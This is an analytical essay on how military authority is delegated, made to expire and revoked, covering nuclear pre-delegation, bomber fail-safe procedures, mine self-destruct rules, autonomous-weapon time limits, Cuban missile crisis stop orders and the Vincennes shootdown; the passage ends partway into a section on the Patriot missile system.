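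Blair's best evidence is the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. The command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, which meant letting one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty. It therefore needed to end each control centre's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code". Crews would then receive the code only with the launch order. If Blair quotes the history correctly, crews had held the code until that change, whatever its digits, and the Air Force denied only that the digits were zeros in the sentence he was answering.

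The panel was in the launch centre, not the warhead, so it was not strictly a permissive action link. It was meant to serve the same purpose, but for about 15 years it probably added a step to a launch that would not have stopped a crew. A president who lost contact with a crew during that time was relying on the crew's discipline. Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

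### Bombers that turn back

In the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command adopted a procedure, which it first called fail-safe and then positive control, that let it launch bombers on a warning of attack without committing itself to a strike. Crews took off at once so that missiles could not catch them on the ground. They flew to a set line outside Soviet territory and turned back there unless they received an order to go on. Crew members had to check the order against codes they carried before they obeyed it.

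The value of the procedure lies in what happens when a message goes missing.

| What the president wants, when no message gets through | Crews attack unless recalled | Crews return unless ordered on |
|---|---|---|
| An attack | The attack goes ahead | The bombers come home and the attack fails |
| No attack | Bombs fall because of a false alarm | The bombers come home |

Positive control risks a failed attack to rule out the accidental war in the bottom row. If the people at home spend the whole flight arguing over whether the warning was false, the bombers still come back.

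This protection ends once a crew has received a valid order and flown past the line. From then on, silence means that the crew should continue, and stopping it takes a recall that gets through. The procedure also looked alarming to the Soviet Union, which complained to the UN Security Council in April 1958 about American bombers flying towards its borders. Soviet radar operators had no way to check the assurance that the bombers would turn round.

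For years the procedure also depended on the crew to turn back at the line, because the bombs aboard would work even without an order. It also did not guard against a commander who could send a valid order himself. Bellovin quotes a general who had served under Thomas Power, a head of the Strategic Air Command, and used to worry that Power "was not stable" while he controlled so many weapons. The Air Force's bombers did not have coded control systems until 1976 or 1977. On the later B-1 bomber, ground staff opened the weapons' own locks before an alert take-off, but a further coded switch kept the crew from releasing the weapons until an authorisation code arrived, so a crew that heard nothing had neither the authority nor the ability to attack.

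Ballistic missiles have no such line and no recall, so every control has to work before they leave the silo. According to a 1962 Minuteman manual that Blair quotes, one kind of malfunction alarm meant that about half the conditions for a launch had been met and that one more error could start a countdown. Recalibrating the missile would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, the Strategic Air Command could only park a truck on the silo lid and hope the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened.

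### Mines and torpedoes that must become harmless

Whoever lays a mine gives it standing authority to attack any ship or person that sets it off, and no one makes a further decision before it explodes. Mines left from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking ships after peace was made, and in 1907 governments agreed to limits on naval mines in the Eighth Hague Convention.

Under the convention, a navy may lay unanchored contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss. In each case, permission to use the weapon ends without a signal once the weapon leaves the conditions under which someone chose to use it.

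However, the convention sets no deadline for disarming an anchored mine that stays on its mooring. Navies need only do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time, warn shipping about mines they no longer watch, and remove the mines after the war. Countries whose mines did not meet the standard promised to convert them as soon as possible, but set no date. The rules apply only when every country in the war is a party to the convention, and only to mines that explode on contact.

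Governments set firmer limits for land mines in 1996, in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The strictest rules apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. Makers must design these mines so that no more than 10 per cent fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

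If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, the protocol allows up to 1,000 to be intact after 30 days and up to ten to still work after 120 days. If 1,000 self-destruct devices fail, the backup can therefore fail in only ten of those mines, or one in a hundred. The backup can be much more dependable because it relies on an essential part, usually a battery, running out, whereas a self-destruct device has to function to make the mine safe.

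These are design standards, and actual results depend on manufacture and handling. Even a minefield that meets them is unsafe to farm, because up to 1,000 mines remain, all containing explosive, and nobody can tell by looking which ten are live.

The protocol also has gaps. Forces may hand-lay anti-personnel mines that have neither feature if they fence, mark and guard the area and clear the mines before abandoning it. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need the features only "to the extent feasible". A government could postpone compliance for its older mines by up to nine years. Countries that joined the Ottawa Convention of 1997 gave up all anti-personnel mines, including those with timers.

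### Time and area limits on autonomous weapons

The United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Unlike a mine, it can travel, so a limit on its authority has to cover distance as well as time. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do this must stop or get further input from an operator before continuing. The original 2012 directive limited only time.

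The two limits are connected, because a moving weapon's reach grows with the time allowed. A hypothetical drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for up to 30 minutes could end up anywhere within 50 kilometres of its launch point, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. If its authority to attack lapsed after five minutes, it could attack only within about 8 kilometres, an area of about 220 square kilometres, which is a thirty-sixth of the original.

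Unlike the drafters at The Hague, the department set no numerical limits. The limits depend on what the commander intends. This suits a document that covers everything from missile defences to small drones, but it also allows a long search over a wide area if the commander intends one.

When an enemy jams the link to a weapon, the result depends on how much the weapon can do alone. Most drones today need a continuous connection to an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes how most of them fall or drift off course if jamming or terrain breaks that connection. Their authority ends at once, but an enemy who jams the link can choose when, and a falling armed drone is hardly safe.

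The 2012 directive dealt with an intermediate case, an unmanned craft whose operator selects the targets. If the craft loses contact, it may attack targets the operator has already chosen, but it must not select new ones by itself. Under the 2023 text, a fully autonomous weapon with a jammed link must stop when it reaches the limit of its time or area, because it cannot request an operator's input.

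Jamming also gives armies a strong reason to build weapons that need no link. CSIS judges that no one has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone, but that Russia has come closest with its V2U. Once such a weapon has no link, only limits set before launch still work. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026 would require methods for intervening in or terminating an autonomous weapon's operation, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. However, operators cannot manually control a distant drone while the enemy is jamming its link.

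The directive may soon change. It is valid only for a limited period, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted in a review that found it inadequate to the risks. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. An article in Just Security in late July described the update as pending, and the department does not appear to have published one since, so the 2023 text is the latest available. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policy, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum.

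CSIS wants the new version to cover the software that assigns targets to many drones, as well as the drones themselves. If the department agrees, the time limit will matter more than it does now. A drone's battery ends its flight even if no one has set a limit, but targeting software on a server can run indefinitely, and its authority will expire on its own only if someone has set a limit.

### The price of a deadline

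A time limit caps the revocation window. If leaders can't reach the holder, they can decline to renew the authority and wait for it to expire. Short-lived software credentials work the same way. But an accidental break in communications also prevents renewal, so the authority lapses even when everyone wants it to continue.

Simple arithmetic shows how closely the benefit and the cost are tied. Suppose headquarters renews an authority at regular intervals, each time for a full term. When the link fails, the holder has at least one term minus one interval left. For the authority to survive a break of a given length,

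term ≥ longest break to survive + interval between renewals

If authority is renewed hourly and has to survive communication breaks of up to six hours, its term has to be at least seven hours. A withdrawal that can't be delivered may then take up to seven hours to work. To survive a three-day break, the term has to be 73 hours, and a withdrawal may take that long as well. Renewing more often reduces only the extra hour. Leaders who want authority to last through a long break can't end it any sooner during one.

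Nuclear pre-delegation is the extreme case because the authority had to outlast the president and perhaps everyone entitled to renew it. No fixed term would have been long enough, and under the 1959 instructions the authority remained in force when no message arrived.

Opponents can also exploit deadlines. An army that knows a minefield will destroy itself in 30 days can wait, and one that knows a drone needs renewed permission can jam the renewal. The June 2026 White House memorandum addresses a similar risk from suppliers by directing agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A licence that lapses unless its vendor renews it would give the vendor that power, so a military that wants expiry has to control the renewals itself.

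A deadline may also make the holder hurry, because it could create the "use them or lose them" pressure that Feaver and Geers describe, even without an attack. An officer who may fire until midnight, and who expects to need the weapon at one o'clock, has a reason to fire at 11:45 on evidence he would otherwise have found too thin. The more he loses by waiting, the stronger that reason is. A bomber crew that turned back at its line still had its aircraft and bombs and could fly again the next day, so it had little reason to press on. A missile battery about to be overrun, with no working radio and a code that expires in ten minutes, has a strong reason to fire.

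## Stop orders sent during a crisis

When delegated authority has no expiry date, leaders who want it back have to send an order. Both governments sent several such orders during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. On 22 October President Kennedy announced that American spy planes had found them and declared a naval "quarantine" of the island. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Between those dates, both leaders tried to restrict their own officers, but they did not always know what those officers thought they were allowed to do.

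### General Pliyev's warheads

General Issa Pliyev commanded almost 43,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. Besides the long-range missiles that Kennedy had found, Pliyev's force received 98 short-range tactical nuclear warheads, meant for use against an invading army. Eighty were for cruise missiles, 12 were for the Luna battlefield rocket, and six were bombs for aircraft. American officials learned of these warheads only in 1992. As far as the National Security Archive (2013) could establish, officers in Cuba needed codes from Moscow to fire the long-range missiles but could fire the tactical weapons without any.

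Historians still disagree about whether Soviet commanders in Cuba had permission to use tactical nuclear weapons without further orders from Moscow. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that they had received it orally in Moscow before they left. A written draft order of 8 September 1962 would have let them decide to use the weapons if the United States attacked and they could not contact Moscow. The American instructions of 1959 set much the same condition. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed the draft. Svetlana Savranskaya, writing in the Wilson Center's *Cold War Crises*, thinks Khrushchev was probably unwilling to give the authority away. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, believes that Pliyev, the commander in Cuba, never had it. Malinovsky and Zakharov's *Memorandum* (1962)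 to Pliyev, also dated 8 September, reserved for the Soviet government even the decision to start fighting.

On the evening of 22 October the Presidium, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, met to wait for Kennedy's speech. According to the notes in the University of Maryland's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), Khrushchev suggested that the forces should not use atomic weapons at first, but should use the tactical ones if American troops landed from the air. Malinovsky advised waiting, in case the Americans took this as grounds for using their own. At 23:30, two and a half hours before Kennedy spoke, Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel a landing with all his forces, "excluding the weapons of Statsenko's and of all Beloborodov's cargo". General Statsenko commanded the long-range missiles, and General Beloborodov looked after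 the nuclear warheads. The order therefore withheld nuclear weapons and did not include Khrushchev's provision for using tactical ones against an air landing.

An exception in an order to fight is easy to misread, especially for a general who may have heard something different in person. The next order was much plainer. At 16:30 on 27 October, Malinovsky wrote in *Telegram from TROSTNIK to PAVLOV* (1962), titled with the two men's code names, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow. He listed the delivery systems one by one and ended with "Confirm receipt." He left out the exception that the September draft would have made for a commander who had lost contact.

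Savranskaya suggests that the shooting down of an American U-2 spy plane that day may have prompted this telegram, but the times make that unlikely. If Malinovsky's clerk used Moscow time, 16:30 was 9:30 a.m. in Washington, about two hours before the missile hit the plane. The telegram also refers to another numbered message, which suggests that Malinovsky was answering something Pliyev had sent.

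The National Security Archive treats the telegram as indirect evidence for Gribkov's story, since Malinovsky would have had little reason to forbid something nobody thought was allowed. But a nervous minister might also repeat an existing ban, and the word "confirm" fits that reading. Either way, Malinovsky could not be sure what Pliyev believed, and sending a clear prohibition had almost no downside for him.

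Soviet troops were still unloading warheads when Moscow sent the telegram forbidding their use. The cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* had brought 44 tactical warheads for the cruise missiles, which the troops took ashore over the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October. In early November Malinovsky told Pliyev that the tactical weapons should stay in Cuba under his command. Anastas Mikoyan, the deputy premier whom Khrushchev had sent to Havana, proposed training Cubans to take over the remaining Soviet weapons. Soviet leaders gave up the idea after Fidel Castro, without consulting them, ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft. The last warheads left on 1 December, so for five weeks after the telegram Pliyev's officers were still able to use weapons they had no authority to use.

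### Submarine B-59

Malinovsky's list for Pliyev did not include torpedoes. Four Soviet diesel submarines had sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. They took their orders from the Main Naval Staff in Moscow.

Accounts conflict on when the captains were allowed to use the nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive reports oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) compares two books based on interviews with the crews. In one, the captains could use the torpedo only on a special order from the defence minister. In the other, an admiral tells the captains they may use it if attacked, but one captain later opens written instructions that match the stricter rule. Drent finds the stricter version more credible.

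On 24 October the US Navy set out a signal to tell the submarines to surface. A ship would drop four or five harmless explosive charges, and the submarine should then come up heading east. The State Department passed the procedure to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the submarine captains said decades later that they had never received it.

On 27 October an American carrier group trapped the submarine B-59 underwater with its batteries nearly flat. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, recalled that the explosions felt like sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. It was at least 45°C in the compartments, and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had not been able to reach the General Staff. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Savitsky shouts that the war may already have started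 and orders the nuclear torpedo made ready. He then calms down and surfaces after talking to two other officers, one of whom was Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade.

Other accounts put the most dangerous moment after B-59 surfaced that night. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov described aircraft passing 20 or 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on and cannon firing. He said that the captain, Savitsky, blinded and shocked, could have ordered an emergency dive and assumed that he was at war. Arkhipov presented this as a hypothetical and never mentioned use of the nuclear torpedo. Ryurik Ketov, who captained one of the other submarines, told Savranskaya in 2012 that Savitsky did order a dive and call for the torpedo, but could not get down the ladder quickly because a signals officer and his equipment were in the way. According to Ketov, Arkhipov saw that the Americans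 were signalling and called Savitsky back, so the order never reached the torpedo officer.

Ketov was not on B-59, and Orlov was not on the conning tower. Two other B-59 officers left recollections. The National Security Archive reads them as supporting the story of the dive, but Peace News reads them as agreeing with Orlov that Savitsky gave his order under water. Drent warns of far-fetched elements in both books he compares, and the captains' draft report of December 1962 omits the incident. Savitsky may have lost his temper twice, or the witnesses may have placed one outburst at different times.

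Savitsky did not hear from Moscow in any of these versions. The only message that reached him came from the Americans, and he could not tell it from an attack. John Peterson, a retired American captain who had hunted the submarine, later acknowledged that the signalling charges might have sounded very different to the men inside it.

### The reprisal Kennedy held back

Kennedy and his advisers had decided on 23 October that if someone shot down a U-2, American aircraft would probably respond by promptly attacking the anti-aircraft missile site responsible. Kennedy kept the decision to attack for himself but let Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, make it if he could not reach Kennedy.

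Late on the morning of 27 October a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The news reached Kennedy's advisers during their meeting that afternoon, and several of them wanted to carry out the plan. Kennedy chose to wait, intending to respond if anyone fired on the next day's flights. Dino Brugioni, then a CIA photo analyst, later wrote that General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, was preparing the strike when the White House told him to wait for a direct order from the president, and that LeMay was furious but did so. Other evidence of the military's reaction is thin. The Joint Chiefs met for six and a half hours that day, but the National Security Archive (2022) reports that only brief notes survive because the Chiefs decided in the 1970s to destroy the tapes and transcripts.

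This was the easiest of the crisis's stop orders to carry out. The reprisal still needed Kennedy's approval, so he could stop it by withholding that approval, and no aircraft had to be called back. The pressure on him came from the expectation the plan had created. Officers who have prepared a reprisal for four days may feel that a president who declines to order it has broken a promise to their pilots.

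Kennedy was also right to hold back because the Soviet government had not ordered the shootdown, though he could not have known this. According to Savranskaya, the Soviet commanders in Cuba had no authority to shoot the plane down. By most accounts, two of Pliyev's subordinates gave the order after failing to reach him. A strike on the site would have punished the Soviet government for their decision and killed Soviet soldiers on the day Khrushchev was looking for a settlement.

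Malinovsky then had to restrain the same missile crews. At 16:00 on 28 October he told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty" in shooting down the plane. This was a weak order, since an officer could take it to mean that he should wait a little longer next time. By 18:30 Malinovsky was referring to an order not to use the missiles at all, and he also told Pliyev to ground his fighters.

### The Jupiters in Turkey

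Kennedy also worried that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviets might attack the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy in return, and someone there might fire before asking Washington. The United States had placed 15 of the missiles in Turkey and 30 in Italy. Allied crews operated them, and Americans held the warheads.

On 22 October Kennedy asked for a new message telling those in charge not to fire without his specific authorisation, even under attack. The White House tapes record Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, passing on the Joint Chiefs' objection. The Chiefs thought that standing orders already required this and that a special reminder would cast doubt on those orders. Kennedy insisted, and the message went out that day.

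The Chiefs had a point, because officers who get a special reminder in one crisis may wonder whether the rule still holds if none comes in the next. But Kennedy was not sure how officers understood their standing orders, and repeating an order would do far less harm than a mistaken launch.

Kennedy did not want to rely on obedience alone, so the message also included an order to destroy the missiles rather than allow an unauthorised launch. A rogue crew would have had to get past the American custodians to launch them. Malinovsky's telegram to Pliyev contained no comparable instruction.

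### Two reversals in twenty minutes

On 12 May 1975 Cambodia's new Khmer Rouge government seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*. President Ford ordered Marines to recover the ship and its crew, and jets from the carrier *Coral Sea* to bomb targets on the Cambodian mainland. On the evening of 14 May, Washington time, when the first jets were already in the air, Cambodian radio announced that the government would release the ship but did not mention the crew.

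Ford told the Pentagon to hold the first strike. About 20 minutes later, he decided that the broadcast was not enough and told it to go ahead. In his memoir, *A Time to Heal* (1979), he wrote that the Pentagon reported the strike as completed, although the jets had dropped their bombs into the sea. He guessed that communications had failed or that the delay had left the aircraft short of fuel.

The order to stop reached aircraft in flight through a long chain of command in a few minutes, and the pilots obeyed it. The order to resume failed, and Ford did not learn this at the time. A jet flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers about 270 kilometres in 20 minutes, and it burns fuel whether it attacks or circles. By the time a second order arrives, the pilot may no longer be able to carry out the first. He also has to work out which of the two contradictory orders came last.

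Later waves did bomb the mainland. Ford wrote that he had ordered a fourth strike and never cancelled it, but it did not happen either. The crew was safe by then, so someone at the Pentagon may have thought another attack pointless. But officers who have just seen the president change his mind twice have more reason to guess what he wants.

The double reversal did little harm, because the crew came home whether or not the first wave bombed. If the Marines fighting on a nearby island had depended on that strike, the double reversal could have led to deaths. An unsure leader can do less damage by delaying a launch than by launching and then recalling, if the situation allows a delay.

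### Proving that a stop order is real

An officer who receives a stop order has to authenticate it, which means checking that it is genuine. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how the early Soviet system authenticated orders to release weapons. The General Staff gave each unit codes in advance, and the unit compared the code in an order with its own copy. The weapons had no locks at that time, so the code proved only that the sender was entitled to give the order.

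A strict check blocks forged stop orders but also makes officers reject some genuine ones. A longer code, for example, is harder to guess, but radio noise is more likely to garble it.

Careful design can largely resolve the conflict between accepting garbled but genuine stop orders and rejecting forged ones. Suppose an order carries a six-letter code over a link that garbles each letter 2 per cent of the time. All six letters arrive intact with probability 0.98^6, or about 89 per cent, so a crew that requires a perfect match rejects about one genuine order in nine. If the crew accepts one wrong letter, it recognises more than 99 per cent of genuine orders. A forger's random guess then has about a one in two million chance of success, which is higher than the one in 309 million under the strict rule but still very small.

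The code does not help if the enemy has stolen it, if the whole message is lost, or if the crew has no radio contact. An enemy can also record a genuine stop order and broadcast it again a week later. To prevent that, each code should work only once, and each order should carry a number or a time. A pilot in the *Coral Sea*'s position could also use the number or time to see which order is the latest. Malinovsky numbered and timed his prohibition, and he asked for a receipt so he could find out if it had not arrived.

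The American ships that used explosive charges to signal to the Soviet submarine B-59 gave its crew no way to verify the signal. Anyone can drop explosives on a submarine, and only a notice sent to Moscow explained what these charges meant. The notice did not reach the submarine captains, and without it, better charges would not have made the signal more believable.

Officers also judge an order by whether it makes sense. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault caused an automatic alert order to go out to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. According to Podvig, only one obeyed, and the rest recognised that the order was a mistake. Their scepticism was useful in peacetime, but in a battle, when stopping seems absurd, the same instinct could lead an officer to dismiss a real stop order that had passed every formal check. Sending a short reason with the order may help, though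 a forger can also include one.

Soviet military writers preferred that nuclear weapons stay unused unless an order to fire was proven genuine. In *The Transition by Troops from Combat Operations*, Postovalov and a co-author (1974) argued that authentication should be good enough to prevent commanders from using nuclear weapons on their own when they were under threat or cut off. Under that rule, as with bombers that turn back at a set line, a lost message leaves the weapons unused, and leaders need fewer stop orders. Forces meant to keep fighting without contact can't use this rule.

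A stop order needs less proof that it is genuine when a false one would do little harm. For instance, a forged order to disable the Jupiter missiles would have deprived NATO of 45 missiles that the United States removed the following spring.

### How much of it was luck

All four Cuban episodes ended well, but most of the orders never faced a real test.

| Order | Sent | Reached | Believed | Obeyed |
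|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow's nuclear ban to Pliyev | Yes | Probably | No known sign of doubt | Yes, but no invasion came |
| American signal to B-59 to surface | Yes | The charges did, their explanation did not | Not at first | Yes, with its batteries nearly flat |
| Kennedy's hold on the U-2 reprisal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under protest |
| Jupiter instructions | Yes, over the Chiefs' objection | Probably | No known sign of doubt | Nobody tried to fire |
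| Ford's order to hold the first strike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ford's order to resume | Yes | Late or garbled | Unclear | Not by the first wave |

Pliyev's case is the most misleading if judged only by its outcome, because his officers obeyed the ban while nobody was attacking them. The National Security Archive concludes that they would in all likelihood have used tactical nuclear weapons at once if American troops had landed. If so, the ban would have failed in the one situation it was written for. The evidence for that conclusion dates mostly from before the final telegram or comes from veterans' later statements, so it doesn't show whether the officers would have obeyed such an explicit order. Khrushchev complicated matters further on 28 October when, according to the University of Maryland's notes of the meeting, he told the Presidium that there was an order to strike back if attacked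 but did not specify with which weapons.

Four good outcomes are also weak evidence. If each episode had carried a 20 per cent chance of disaster, all four would still have ended well about 41 per cent of the time, and even at 50 per cent each, they would have done so one time in sixteen. The episodes were not independent, because a disaster in any one would have changed the others. The Cold War International History Project (2024) describes many other possible flashpoints around the world that week, most of them unknown to the leaders, so these four are just the ones historians have documented best.

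The orders that passed a real test, Kennedy's hold and Ford's, went to officers who had working communications and no enemy about to overrun them, while B-59 had neither advantage. According to Peace News, Savitsky needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire, which would have been a real safeguard. Arkhipov's presence was closer to chance, since the brigade had spread its staff officers among the four submarines and could have put him on another.

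## Changing rules of engagement in a deployed force

The stop orders of October 1962 went to a few commanders and concerned a few weapons. Armed forces more often change the authority of thousands of people at once by rewriting their rules of engagement, the orders on when, where and how they may use force. A new rule has to reach everyone who might fire, and each of them may have to apply it within seconds and without asking anyone.

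### Standing rules and supplements

American forces start from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement* (2005), which cover operations worldwide. The rules stay in effect until someone rescinds them, according to *Purpose And Scope*, a summary of the rules. The 2005 text lists three earlier instructions that it cancels. This avoids the problem Lay noticed in 1958, when an old grant of nuclear authority remained in force alongside a new one.

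Commanders add supplemental measures for a particular mission. In the American system, these are mostly restrictions, because a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a supplemental measure forbids it or reserves the decision for a higher authority. Senior leaders can declare an enemy force hostile, and troops may then attack its members whatever they are doing. Without such a declaration, troops must wait for conduct that justifies force.

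Unit commanders always keep the right and the duty to defend their unit, even when other permissions to use force are withdrawn. They may respond to a hostile act, meaning an attack, or to hostile intent, meaning the threat of an imminent attack. The more broadly "hostile intent" is defined, the less a commander can restrict the use of force by tightening the other rules. Many soldiers also came to believe, mistakenly, that self-defence was the legal basis for their use of force, which the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) attributes partly to imprecise definitions in the 2005 rules and later directives. A soldier who believes this will notice little difference when a commander withdraws every other permission.

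A change usually begins when a commander finds that the current rules do not fit the situation. Operations staff and military lawyers draft a request describing the situation and the measure they want, and send it to whoever can grant it, sometimes the defense secretary. The approval comes back as a formal message. Each headquarters down the chain of command writes the change into its own orders, and units then brief soldiers on it, print it on pocket cards and rehearse it with invented incidents. Lawyers and operations officers must "speak the same language" throughout, according to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), an American military legal manual. *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (Martins, 1994) calls the rules "a matter of training, not lawyering". A soldier under fire tends to do what he has practised, so a new rule may take effect well after the date on the message.

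Commanders at any level can make the rules stricter for the people below them, but they must report any restriction on something the defense secretary approved. Only the level that imposed a restriction, or a higher one, can relax it.

### Weapons control status and command by negation

Air defenders need a faster method, so a headquarters can use a single word to change their weapons control status, a standing order on how freely they may fire.

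| Status | What crews may fire at |
|---|---|
| Free | Anything they have not identified as friendly |
| Tight | Only what they have identified as hostile |
| Hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a specific order |

The status sets how sure a crew must be about a target, not who must approve the shot, though people confuse the two. Riggs (2004), a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot missile battalion in 2003, took "weapons free" in *Blue On Blue* to mean that the battalion could launch without higher approval. A commander who withdraws permission to fire on less certain targets may leave in place permission to fire without higher approval, or the reverse.

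Under command by negation, which the US Navy uses in fighting at sea, subordinates act on their own judgement, keep their superior informed and carry on unless the superior forbids it. This saves time waiting for approval, but if a veto is lost or late, the act goes ahead. The superior also has to recognise a mistake in time to stop it. On 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and narrowly missed another. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders saw the danger too late to use "Bittersweet", the Navy's one-word warning for possible friendly fire.

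### The *Stark* and the *Vincennes*

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles into the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 of the crew. The *Stark* did not fire back. A Navy inquiry found that the existing rules had allowed the captain to warn the aircraft and, if it ignored him, to defend the ship before it was hit. The Navy relieved him of command.

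The text of the rules therefore needed little loosening, and the revision that followed mainly changed the emphasis. It clarified that commanders could act on hostile intent, did not have to be shot at first, and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their people. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the revision in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

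In April 1988, after a day of fighting between the American and Iranian navies, President Reagan widened the rules again to let American ships fire on Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant vessels. Before that, American ships could only manoeuvre to deter such attacks, and could fire only to defend themselves (Cox 2018, *The Fog of War*).

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* left San Diego for the Gulf that month, five days after getting the order. Because it left early, it missed two of the usual preparatory exercises, but in May the crew completed three exercises that tested their understanding of the current rules. Their arrival briefing discussed airliners in general but not particular routes or schedules.

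On the morning of 3 July the ship's helicopter reported fire from Iranian gunboats. The captain, William Rogers, pursued them into Iranian waters, which standing orders forbade. Cox gives the report of fire as the reason, so a claim of self-defence had overridden a restriction. The admiral commanding the task force, who did not know where the ship was, allowed Rogers to shoot at the boats, and the *Vincennes* opened fire at 9:43. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and climbed towards the fighting.

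An operator on the *Vincennes* picked up a military identification signal, probably from an aircraft still on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. People in the control room came to believe that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching. At 9:51 Rogers told the task force that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, and asked the admiral to agree. The admiral agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The admiral had no usable live data link, so he couldn't check what Rogers had told him. The aircraft did not answer the warnings. Rogers let it pass the 20-mile mark without firing. In the half-minute before he decided, an operator reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's radar showed it climbing the whole time. Rogers gave the order to fire at 9:54, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

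Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that Rogers had applied the correct rules properly, given what his crew told him, and advised leaving the rules unchanged. Some good evidence supports the view that the crew's errors explain the disaster. The crew of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, were watching the same aircraft under the same rules. Their captain, David Carlson, saw it climb, pointed his missile radar at it and got no reaction, and concluded that it was an airliner. He assumed that the crew of the *Vincennes*, with their better radar, knew more than he did, so he kept his conclusion to himself. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been "pivotal" for Rogers.

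The comparison with the *Sides* is not quite fair, because Carlson was not in a gunfight. Crowe's defence of the crew makes the rules look more important. He argued that if nobody had called the aircraft an F-14, it would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also doubted that the altitude report alone would have settled the matter. If Crowe was right, the crew could have read every instrument correctly and still have fired, because officers had come to regard an aircraft that flew towards them without answering as a threat until proven otherwise. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers never got the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight.

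Fogarty lists the *Stark* among the reasons for Rogers's decision. Recent experience may also have misled crews. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, only two of them to airliners, although more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the area every week.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts much of the blame on software that contractors had developed with too little help from the people who would use it, rather than on the rules or the crew. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude as it changed, so he relied on spoken reports. Cox adds that the computer had reassigned the airliner's first track number to a Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about that number, the answer correctly described the Navy jet, not the airliner. Fogarty could not fully explain the reports of a descent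 but suspected stress.

The rules cannot be the whole explanation, since Carlson had the same ones. But I wouldn't clear them altogether, because they left so little room for a mistake that one bad report may have been enough. Censors removed almost all of the rules from the published investigation, so outsiders can't check how much weight they required a captain to give to the chance of hitting an airliner.

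### Two Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American missile system with two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to shoot down ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, but it could defend itself against missiles that home in on radars.

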